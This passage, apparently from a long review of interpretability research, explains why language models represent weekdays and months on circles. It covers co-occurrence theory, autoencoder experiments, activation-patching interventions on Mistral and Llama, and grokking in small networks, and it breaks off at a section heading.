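In the work described so far, researchers recognised a circle and then measured it. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared it with six alternatives, including a line, a semicircle and a set of unordered clusters. Each shape implies a distance between any two dates. For a circle of radius 1, two dates separated by a fraction δ of the year should be

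2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ))

apart. The method looks for a linear projection into three dimensions that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. It then calculates the error, called stress, on examples that it did not use for fitting:

stress = Σ(actual distance − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)².

The method uses the calendar to choose its projection, so its results have to be checked on the held-out examples. Tiblias and colleagues also repeated the fitting with shuffled labels, which gave consistently high stress.

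The prompts described three people who did something on different dates and ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". In most of the models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, a circle best fitted the representations of the dates at the last token of the prompt. When the cue was "The only person born in spring is", the same dates formed separate clusters instead. The arrangement at the last token therefore depends on the cue as well as the dates.

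Tiblias and colleagues attribute the circle to the fact that dates repeat every year, but the question about the bus does not involve a loop. To find who went first, a model needs the order from January to December, with 1 January and 31 December at opposite ends. The circle may simply carry over from the model's general representation of dates. The shapes also had similar scores, and establishing a clear winner for each task took 500 rounds of resampling. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold several valid arrangements at once.

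They also tested whether the model uses the fitted subspace by adding random noise to it at the date's last token, in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise had no detectable effect in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions. These results show that the model relies on information in the subspace, but not that it relies on the circular arrangement, since noise would also damage dates stored along a line.

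The same method can test shapes with more dimensions. For the locations of cities, a sphere fitted better than the flat and cylindrical alternatives in all three models tested. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a sphere for the positions of stars and constellations, which it classifies as irreducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues. These results give some support to the suggestion by Engels and colleagues that the search for planes missed features with more dimensions.

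### How context changes the rings

A model can also form a new ring while it reads a prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" in a ring, then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of word pairs that were neighbours on the ring. With enough pairs, the average activations for the words formed the same ring in the first two principal components.

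They repeated the experiment with the seven weekdays in a shuffled order. At layer 21, the calendar ring remained in the first two components, and a new ring matching the shuffled order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring, even though the calendar ring was more prominent in the plot.

If a shuffled ring happens to move through the week two or three days at a time, one of the smaller weekday planes already has the same order before the model reads any pairs. The model's accuracy is therefore better evidence that it learned the new order than the plot is.

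Park and colleagues explain the new rings using Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours. This energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They also proved that if a set of vectors minimises this energy without collapsing, a plot of its first two principal components shows the network of neighbours, which for a ring is a circle. A circle can therefore appear in a PCA plot just because neighbouring items have similar vectors.

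The calendar ring looked different in ordinary text, where activations for the same day were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short web excerpts, each ending in a weekday, and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token. The typical spread for a single day was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

To find the cause of the spread, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, so the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring. Plots based on uniform test sentences leave out much of this shift, so they look tidier than plots of natural text.

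### What the plots can establish

The calendar order is unlikely to be an accident. However, the earlier odds of 1 in 360 for the days and about 1 in 20 million for the months assume that the researcher looked at only one plane. Engels and colleagues examined the first four components, which form six planes, and showed the planes with the clearest circles. Even if they had considered all six, the probability of finding calendar order in at least one by chance would be at most 1 in 60 for the days and about 1 in 3.3 million for the months. The same order also appears in other models, which makes coincidence even less likely.

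Gupta and colleagues calculated the shortest closed route through the average activations for the seven weekdays. They measured distances in the full activation space, so they did not have to choose a plane. The route followed calendar order in every ring they fitted, including those at each layer from 2 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B.

A plot of two components can still leave out most of what an activation contains. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences that gave both a clock time and a day, the first component accounted for 19.5% of the variation and almost entirely reflected the time. The weekday ring was in the second and third components, which together accounted for 25%. A plot of the first two components would have shown the clock time and only one of the ring's two dimensions.

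A clear shape also doesn't show that a model can use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) revisited Park and colleagues' task and found that models often could not apply the new arrangements flexibly, even after forming them. Similarly, GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

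## Why text statistics produce circles

GPT-2's failure at calendar questions suggests that its circles do not come from skill at calendar arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such circles to a regularity in ordinary text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February occur together about as often as November and December do. Karkada and colleagues prove that a simple method of learning word vectors turns this regularity into a circle.

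### From counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur near each other, in this case within 16 words. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The theory uses the relative difference between the two,

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

M is zero for unrelated words, positive for words that occur together more often than chance, and negative for words that occur together less often. It lies between −2 and 2. M closely approximates an older measure called pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ. For example, a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance has an M of 0.67, close to the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69).

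Word2vec never builds the table M, but Karkada had shown in earlier work with other colleagues that its training comes close to finding the vectors whose dot products best match the entries of M. The best vectors are built from M's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v, one for each word, that multiplying by M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and a word's coordinate in each dimension is its entry in that eigenvector multiplied by √λ.

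The shape the months form therefore depends on the eigenvectors of their part of the table. Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for any two months is a function C of the distance between them, counted the shorter way round the year. This makes the months' part of the table circulant, so its eigenvectors are the sines and cosines behind the rotation planes described earlier, and C determines only the eigenvalues.

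### A seven-day example

Suppose the entries for the weekdays are 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Take the wave that completes one cycle per week, cos(2πj/7), where j runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Its values are 1 on Monday, 0.623 on Tuesday and Sunday, −0.223 on Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.901 on Thursday and Friday. Multiplying Monday's row of the table by this wave gives

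1 + 2(0.6)(0.623) + 2(0.3)(−0.223) + 2(0.1)(−0.901) ≈ 1.43.

Tuesday's row gives

0.623 + 0.6(1 − 0.223) + 0.3(0.623 − 0.901) + 0.1(−0.223 − 0.901) ≈ 0.894,

which is 1.43 times Tuesday's own value of 0.623. The other rows work the same way, so the wave is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of about 1.43. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and together the two place each day at an angle on a circle.

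| Cycles per week | Turn per day | Eigenvalue | Radius of circle | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | none | 3.00 | none | removed |
| 1 | 51.4° | 1.43 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 2 | 102.9° | 0.32 | 0.30 | 16% |
| 3 | 154.3° | 0.25 | 0.27 | 12% |

The constant eigenvector gives every day the same coordinate, so centring (subtracting the average day) removes it. The three pairs of waves account for all the remaining variance, and the calendar circle has by far the largest share.

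Using all seven eigenvectors reproduces the table exactly. An embedding with only three dimensions would keep the constant and the main circle. Its dot products would be 0.68 for neighbouring days, 0.34 for days two apart and 0.06 for days three apart, compared with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the original table. The circle is therefore a good summary of the table when the embedding has few dimensions.

For the months, Karkada and colleagues found that C falls roughly exponentially with distance. They add up the contributions from successive years, because "April" and "January" in the same passage may refer to the January before or the January after. On a finely divided year, the wave with n cycles per year then has an amplitude proportional to

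1/√(1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls with distance. Faster waves are always smaller, so the first two principal components show the circle. The third shows a wave with two cycles per year, which bends the loop into the shape of a saddle or a Pringles crisp. This accounts for the bends that Modell and colleagues saw.

The theory also covers sequences that do not loop, such as historical years. Their eigenvectors are also waves, but they do not complete a whole number of cycles between the first year and the last. Plotting the first two components gives an open curve, which can look like a circle with a gap, as it does for years in GPT-2.

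### Tests on Wikipedia and on a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences of the 25,000 most common words in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The month table was close to circulant, and the exponential curve fitted it well except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. An error on the diagonal adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it changes the relative sizes of the waves but not their order.

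The vectors learned from these counts put the months on a circle, with "May" out of place because it is also a verb. When the researchers treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the vectors for the 365 dates also followed the predicted waves. The vectors for historical years did too, except for kinks around the two world wars caused by Wikipedia's heavy coverage of them.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues in the Wikipedia table are negative. Karkada and colleagues prove a version without this assumption, but it requires statistics from the whole vocabulary, so they used the simpler one for their predictions. The predictions match the relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their overall scale.

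*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the month analysis on text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. The averages for each interval still explained 87% of the variation between entries in the table. Under exact symmetry, the eigenvalues would come in equal pairs. They were 2.17 and 1.59 for the main circle, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the wave with two cycles per year. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, where the theory gives 30 and 60.

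"May" is also a verb, and it occurred 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months. Keeping only the occurrences next to a number or another month left 3,129, and the average cosine between predicted and actual month positions rose from 0.90 to 0.96. With shuffled month labels, the average cosine was 0.35.

Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the word vectors come from the same table as the predictions, and the geometry follows mathematically once the counts are nearly symmetrical. The informative results are that the counts do have this symmetry, and that Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model trained to predict the next token, shows the same geometry. Karkada and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and found the predicted circle in its activations at the last token. In these prompts, "May" moved into its proper place over successive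 layers. When the prompt was only the month's name, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. The theorems do not cover this effect of context, since they apply to methods that give each word one fixed vector.

### Why the circle survives without month pairs

To test whether the circle comes only from months that appear together, Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month-with-month entries of M to zero, as if the months occurred together no more often than chance. They then learned 1,000-dimensional vectors from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original values of those entries.

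The information had to come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the researchers' explanation, the time of year is a hidden variable t that affects many words at once. Each word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over t gives

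P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K is the average over the year of g multiplied by a shifted copy of itself. Co-occurrence then depends only on the interval between the two favourite times. The symmetry, which the first version of the theory assumed, is now a consequence.

For example, let g be a cosine wave with an amplitude of 0.5, so that a word is 50% more common than average at its peak and 50% less common six months later. K is then a cosine wave with an amplitude of 0.125. Two words that peak at the same time occur together 12.5% more often than chance, and two words that peak six months apart occur together 12.5% less often than chance.

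This also explains why the deletion had so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only a 12-by-12 block. No entry of M exceeds 2 in absolute value, so zeroing the block can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24, however large the vocabulary. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors hardly change.

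The researchers also learned vectors from a small table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months showed no clear order. They had chosen the seasonal words for how strongly their vectors varied with the months, so this test shows that a few such words are enough to produce the circle, but not that these words produce it in the full vocabulary. The circle also improved as they added randomly chosen words, but more slowly.

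The experiment edited a table, not the text. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would also delete some pairings of months with seasonal words. The theory suggests the circle would survive this too, provided enough seasonal text remained.

### How the circle depends on available space

A network with enough dimensions could give every month a direction at right angles to the rest, so the months would not form a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied when a network arranges them in a circle instead. They cut WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into passages and recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in each, ignoring word order and repetition. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to compress each list through a layer with far fewer than 10,000 dimensions.

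In this network, each word i has a vector wᵢ, and the network represents a passage as the sum of the vectors of its words. To decide whether word i was present, it computes

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where f is 1 for a word in the passage and 0 for any other, the sum runs over all other words, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The sum is called interference, because it lets other words affect the score for word i. Earlier studies mostly treated interference as noise, which a network would limit by keeping vectors far apart and using ReLU to cut off what remained.

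Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help when words tend to occur together. For example, "December" raises the score for "Christmas", usually correctly. Given "Christmas" alone, the network produced a score of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", the other words brought the score closer to 1. When the network uses these correlations, words that share contexts get vectors that lie close together, and the vectors for the months form a circle. PCA on the raw word lists, without the network, gave the same circle.

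This solution is favoured by a tight bottleneck, meaning few dimensions compared with the number of words, and by weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Keeping words separate requires a vector of length about 1 for each word, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of words. In the solution that uses correlations, they add up to roughly the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, using correlations makes the penalty about ten times smaller.

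A synthetic test shows the change from one solution to the other. The researchers generated twelve artificial features with circular correlations, like those of the months, and varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 12. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and ReLU removed the negative score that each feature gave its partner. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs. With twelve, every feature had its own direction and no trace of the circle remained. A network without ReLU used only the leading principal components, whatever the number of dimensions, and never formed the pairs.

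The correlations in the data were the same in every run, so symmetric statistics alone do not guarantee a circle. In the Wikipedia networks, too, the months moved to separate directions as dimensions were added, and they needed fewer dimensions to do so than the first ten Roman numerals. Prieto and colleagues attribute this difference to word frequency, since common words get more of the representation space.

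They found a weekday circle in a second collection of web text, and a month circle in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained the transformer to list the words that had appeared so far, not to predict the next one. Large language models also represent far more features than they have dimensions, and developers usually train them with weight decay. The explanation therefore plausibly applies to them too, but these experiments did not test models that large.

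### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the theory from loops to other kinds of symmetry. Their theorem applies to any group of operations that rearranges a family of words without changing how often the words occur together. The coordinates of the word vectors are then the entries of the group's irreducible representations, which are the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the operations. For a loop, these entries are the sines and cosines already described.

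Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One operation moves every chord up by the same interval, and another exchanges major and minor chords. A table that is unchanged by either operation explained 82% of the variation in how often chords occurred near each other. The theory predicts that major and minor chords form two interleaved circles in the same plane, and the predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the actual ones. Relabelling the chords at random lowered this average to 0.40.

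Moving up one semitone, the smallest step on a piano, is a turn of 150 degrees in the leading plane. A fifth is seven semitones, so it is a turn of 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full circles. Neighbours on the circle are therefore a fifth apart, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. Bach often put chords a fifth apart close together, so the plane that makes them neighbours has the largest eigenvalue. The months appear in calendar order for the same reason.

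For stars and constellations, the corresponding symmetry is rotation of the sky, and the theory predicts a sphere with finer patterns called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the expected order in five of the seven language models whose star representations earlier researchers had published. The evidence from text is weaker. Word vectors from four astronomy books matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions, but the researchers had chosen those books from a set of 24 because the word counts in them already correlated with distances in the sky. Word counts in text8, a general corpus, showed no such correlation.

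Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because the statistics of these families of words have this kind of symmetry. They note that many other families lack it.

### Parallelograms from the same theory

The same mathematics explains why offsets work for other relations. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) describe each word by a list of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine. They assume that each attribute independently affects which words a word occurs with. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. Each important eigenvector corresponds to one attribute, with one sign for words that have it and the opposite sign for words that lack it.

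In their smallest example, s₁ is the strength of royalty and s₂ the strength of gender, and the vectors are

man = 2(1, −√s₁, −√s₂), woman = 2(1, −√s₁, √s₂),

king = 2(1, √s₁, −√s₂), queen = 2(1, √s₁, √s₂).

Woman − man and queen − king both equal (0, 0, 4√s₂), so the four words form a parallelogram. With only the first two coordinates, man and woman would have the same vector, and so would king and queen. The analogy therefore works only if the embedding has enough dimensions to include both attributes.

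These parallelograms are as robust as the month circle, for a similar reason. Korchinski and colleagues took a table of word co-occurrences in Wikipedia and set the entries for matching pairs, such as king and queen, to zero. Accuracy on analogies fell only slightly, because many other words also carry the attributes.

A two-valued attribute is in effect a cycle of length two. Its table is circulant, and its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the only waves that fit on two points. The circle therefore reduces to a line segment, and the step from one end to the other is an offset. This agrees with Dai's theorem, which rules out an offset for "switch to the other gender" but not for the one-way relation "masculine to feminine".

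Karkada and colleagues combined the two cases in a model where each word has both a time of year and a set of two-valued attributes. If time of year and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, some eigenvectors are seasonal waves and others correspond to attributes. A word's vector is then a position on the circle plus a fixed contribution from each attribute. For example, going from "summer" to "summers" would add the same vector as going from "winter" to "winters", while going from "summer" to "winter" or from "summers" to "winters" would rotate the position on the circle.

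A single theory therefore predicts parallelograms for some relations and circles for others, depending on how the words occur in text. Both predictions assume idealised statistics. Real attributes are not fully independent, and words with several meanings, such as "bank", complicate the counts.

### Circles without calendar arithmetic

The word-vector methods in these experiments only had to reproduce which words occur together, yet the months still formed a circle. The task didn't require any calendar arithmetic, such as finding the month six months after August. A month circle in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it for such arithmetic, because ordinary text should produce a circle whether or not the model uses it.

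Vectors for numbers also have periodic patterns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 vary as one counts upwards. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they tested and in older word vectors such as GloVe. Even the frequencies of these numbers in text have these waves, since people favour round numbers.

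The waves can appear even when a linear probe cannot read a number's last digit from the vectors. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The probe scored 85 on the transformer's vectors, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on the LSTM's vectors, although the wave with period 10 was stronger there. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies, the transformer's waves remained, but the probe did no better than chance.

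A wave with period 10 shows that the average vectors for different last digits differ, but the groups can still overlap if numbers with the same last digit are widely scattered. Months don't have this problem in a word embedding, because each position on the circle belongs to a single word. However, their periodic pattern can also come from word frequencies or word pairings without helping with arithmetic.

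Circles can also come from learning a task. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so there were no correlations to copy, yet the number vectors still formed circles. The network needed these circles to calculate, since its accuracy was 94% with only the sine and cosine coordinates and 3% without them.

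The two origins are compatible. Text statistics could place the months on a circle early in training, and later layers could then learn to calculate with it. Karkada and colleagues expect models to use the geometry they inherit from text. Finding out whether a particular model does so requires examining its later layers, because co-occurrence counts cannot show it.

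## Changing the day by moving it on the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether a model uses its circle by changing the day that an activation stood for and checking whether the answer changed to match. The experiments, published in 2024, used Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. These models are small by current standards, with about seven and eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

### The questions

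The weekday prompts had the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the month prompts "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Seven start days and steps of one to seven days gave 49 weekday questions, and twelve start months and steps of one to twelve months gave 144 month questions. Engels and colleagues took the day or month with the highest score as the model's answer, even if another word scored higher.

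| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing despite its circles, so having a circle is not enough to answer the questions.

Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months were one month too early. It correctly answered every question with a step of one or two days but missed all seven with a step of seven days. For example, it gave Sunday as seven days from Monday. Either counting the start day as day one or turning a circle slightly too little would produce this error, so the mistakes don't reveal which method Mistral used. Llama's mistakes followed a different pattern, as 18 of its 20 wrong weekdays were Tuesday or Thursday.

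Both models scored close to chance when Engels and colleagues wrote the same kind of sum as explicit remainder arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports the same weakness in Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later model, even for sums as small as those in calendar questions. The models therefore don't answer calendar questions through a general skill at remainder problems, or at least not one that this notation brings out.

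The scores also depend on the wording. Across three wordings, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 41% to 95% on weekdays and from 19% to 81% on months. The hardest month questions were about when a pregnant woman would give birth. With a plain question such as "What day is two days after Monday?", the model did better on weekdays (92%) than on months (82%), whereas Llama 3 8B did better on months in the table. The table therefore doesn't reliably show whether weekdays or months are harder.

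### Replacing Monday with Thursday

The intervention has two stages. The first finds a circle in the activations at the start item's token, such as "Monday". Let x be one of these activations at a chosen layer, and let W be the matrix that reduces it to its first five principal components. Engels and colleagues then fitted a probe P, a matrix that turns the five components into two coordinates, by minimising

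Σ‖PWx − circle(a)‖², where circle(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)).

The sum is over all prompts, and a is the number of the start day, with Monday as 0. For months, 12 replaces 7.

Using five components instead of all 4,096 coordinates limits overfitting, but the fit is still very flexible because each coordinate on the circle has five adjustable weights and only seven days to match. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about how the model arranges the days, and the second stage is the real test.

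In that stage, the researchers replace x with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(a′) − PWx̄),

where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and a′ is the new day. P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, finds the smallest set of five component values that P maps to a given point, and Wᵀ turns those values back into a full activation. The formula as printed omits PW before the last x̄, but the subtraction only makes sense with it. Applying the probe to x* gives PWx̄ + circle(a′) − PWx̄ = circle(a′), so the new activation lies exactly at the new day's position.

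For example, the researchers can change Monday to Thursday in "Two days from Monday is" as follows:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and discard the activation at "Monday".
2. Take the average activation x̄ in its place. Suppose that its position in the probe's plane is the centre, (0, 0).
3. Find Thursday's position. Thursday is day 3, so its angle is 154.3 degrees and its coordinates are (−0.90, 0.43).
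4. Convert these two numbers into a vector of 4,096 numbers with P⁺ and Wᵀ, and add it to x̄.
5. Put the result at the "Monday" token and run the remaining layers.

The prompt still contains the word "two", so if the later layers read the start day from the circle, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

This method builds the new activation from the label "Thursday" alone, so two numbers specify the day. Ordinary patching would instead copy the activation from a run on "Two days from Thursday is". The method also erases any information about the step (two days) at the day's token, but the step is still available at the token for "two".

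### Results in early and late layers

Logits are the scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. Engels and colleagues measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, which in the example is Wednesday's logit minus Saturday's. A negative difference means that the new answer has become more probable than the original. At −2, it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

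They tried every other start item for every question, which made 294 replacements for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They compared the results with three other changes at the same token:

- replacing the whole activation with the one from a run on the new day;
- replacing only the five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged;
- replacing the whole activation with the average.

In early layers, setting the position on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. This held for both models and both tasks, though the evidence was strongest for weekdays. The average activation cannot explain the effect because it is the same for every start day, so any preference it creates between answers cancels over all pairs of original and new days. The preference for the new answer must come from the two numbers that specify the new day's position on the circle.

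Setting the two circle coordinates also usually worked better than replacing all five components, although the circle's plane lies within those five dimensions. This is probably because replacing the five components leaves the other dimensions as they were for Monday, while the circle method sets them to their average. If the remaining information about Monday weakens the change, the model can also identify the start day from information outside the five components.

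Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the activation with its average because they expected such backup routes. Their result shows that a position on the circle is enough to set the start day when nothing else in the activation contradicts it, but not how much the model relies on the circle in an ordinary run. Moving only the two circle coordinates and leaving everything else in place would test that more directly. Tiblias and colleagues left the rest in place in their noise experiment, but they used a different task.

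An average logit difference also doesn't show how many answers changed, and these averages include questions that the models answered wrongly before any intervention. The error bars probably understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the 294 weekday results were independent, although the results come from only 49 prompts.

The effect of changing the activation at the start item fades at around layers 15 to 17, because by then the model has copied the start item to the last token of the prompt. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found the same limit in Llama-3.1-8B, where even replacing the whole activation there stopped working after these layers.

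Engels and colleagues traced how information moves through the model by patching individual parts of each layer in 40 pairs of prompts, half differing in the start item and half in the step. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The results suggested that the calculation uses MLPs at the start item and the step, a few parts of the attention blocks that copy information to the last token, and further MLPs at the last token. The circle at "Monday" therefore supplies an input that the model combines, at another token, with the step.

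### Sweeping the angle and the radius

The researchers also tried positions that no real day occupies. They replaced circle(a′) in the formula with (r cos θ, r sin θ), using 100 angles and 21 radii from 0 to 2. They ran this test at layer 5 of Mistral for steps of two, three, four and five days, and recorded the highest-scoring day each time.

Positions at the same angle tended to give the same answer at different radii, so the plane divided into sectors. The answer for each sector depended on the step, so the angle represents the start day rather than the answer. For example, a position at Monday's angle should give Wednesday when the step is two and Thursday when it is three.

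Sectors are evidence that the model uses both dimensions. If the later layers used the position along only one direction, all points on a line perpendicular to that direction would give the same answer, and the plane would divide into parallel stripes.

But the model could produce sectors with seven linear read-outs, without calculating an angle. Suppose the later layers have one vector in the plane for each day, all of equal length, and score each day by the dot product of its vector with the position. The highest score then goes to the day whose vector is nearest in angle to the position, whatever the radius.

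Recording only the highest-scoring day also hides gradual changes. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B responds to small movements at layer 2. They found seven spokes of low sensitivity running outwards through the days, with higher sensitivity between them. The radius was also 21–27% smaller when a sentence pointed equally to two days than when it pointed clearly to one.

The path between two days also affects the result. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the circle's centre, where the angle changes quickly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving an activation along a curve fitted through the days shifted probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

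### Using the circle from ordinary text

Engels and colleagues trained the probe on the calendar prompts, so its circle could have differed from the one in Mistral's general representation of weekdays. They therefore repeated the intervention in the layer 8 plane that they had found using a sparse autoencoder on general text.

When they projected the activations from the weekday questions onto this plane, the days formed a clear circle. They then fitted a probe within the plane. This probe has much less freedom than one with five components, because it can rotate, reflect or stretch the plane but cannot reorder the days around the centre.

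They tested this probe at layer 8 and nearby layers, and compared it with the ordinary probe from layer 8. The table gives average logit differences at layers 8 and 6. A more negative number means a stronger preference for the new answer.

| Probe, fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Autoencoder plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

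At layer 8, the autoencoder plane worked somewhat less well. Its difference of −2.01 means the new answer was about 7.5 times as probable as the original, compared with about 13 times for −2.58. At layer 6, the ordinary probe had lost its effect, but the autoencoder plane still made the new answer about 10 times as probable as the original.

The layer 8 result shows that the circle found in general text can control answers to calendar questions. The layer 6 result suggests that the ordinary probe had partly adapted to details of layer 8. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features may be more "true", or at least more robust. One autoencoder, one model and one task are limited evidence for that claim, although the difference at layer 6 is large.

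### Reading the day and adding the step

Engels and colleagues summarised the result on their conference poster as "the circle is causal". The interventions support this for the start item, because when the researchers change its position on the circle, the later layers respond as if the prompt had named another day. In the paper, they make the stronger claim that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". The interventions do not provide the evidence this would require about how the model adds the step.

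Several methods would give the same results in these tests. A model could rotate Thursday's position by two days to reach Saturday, recognise the position as Thursday and look up the answer in a stored table of 49 combinations, or convert Thursday to a number and add two. In each case, moving Monday to Thursday's position would change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

Engels and colleagues looked for more direct evidence at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The main principal components there showed no obvious circle. They then used regression to subtract everything the start item or the step alone could explain. A circle for the answer remains after this subtraction, because neither the start day nor the step alone predicts the answer's position on it. For any one start day, the seven steps lead to each day of the week once, so the positions of the answers average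 to the centre. The same is true for any one step.

At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a very clear circle, with the answers in calendar order. Engels and colleagues say this "suggests" a trigonometric method, like those other researchers had found in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. But a model could find the answer by any method and then represent it on the usual weekday circle. Engels and colleagues also did not intervene on this second circle, so its effect on the output is unknown. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* reliably detected a circle for the answer at the last token only from layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

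## Small networks that do add by rotating

The trigonometric method that Engels and colleagues suggested for Mistral comes from much smaller networks trained only on modular addition with a fixed period. Many of these networks put the numbers on circles and compute the answer from the angles.

### A circle appears when the network generalises

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later answer new ones correctly, a delay called grokking. One was a transformer that added numbers modulo 53. It represented each number with a vector of 256 values, initially random. While the network could only repeat its training examples, PCA showed no structure in these vectors. When it began to answer new sums perfectly, the vectors formed a circle in the first two principal components. Liu and colleagues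 caution that PCA can miss structure, so the plots don't prove that a network must have a circle to generalise.

A simpler network helps explain why the arrangement matters. It adds the vectors for two numbers and passes the total to a decoder, which gives the answer. Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same total as those for 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input and also gives 14 for 5 + 9, even if that sum was not in the training data. The four vectors then form a parallelogram. With enough examples of ordinary addition, the vectors settle at equal intervals along a straight line, so "add one" is a fixed offset. When the sums wrapped around, the same kind of network arranged the numbers in a circle instead.

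### The clock method

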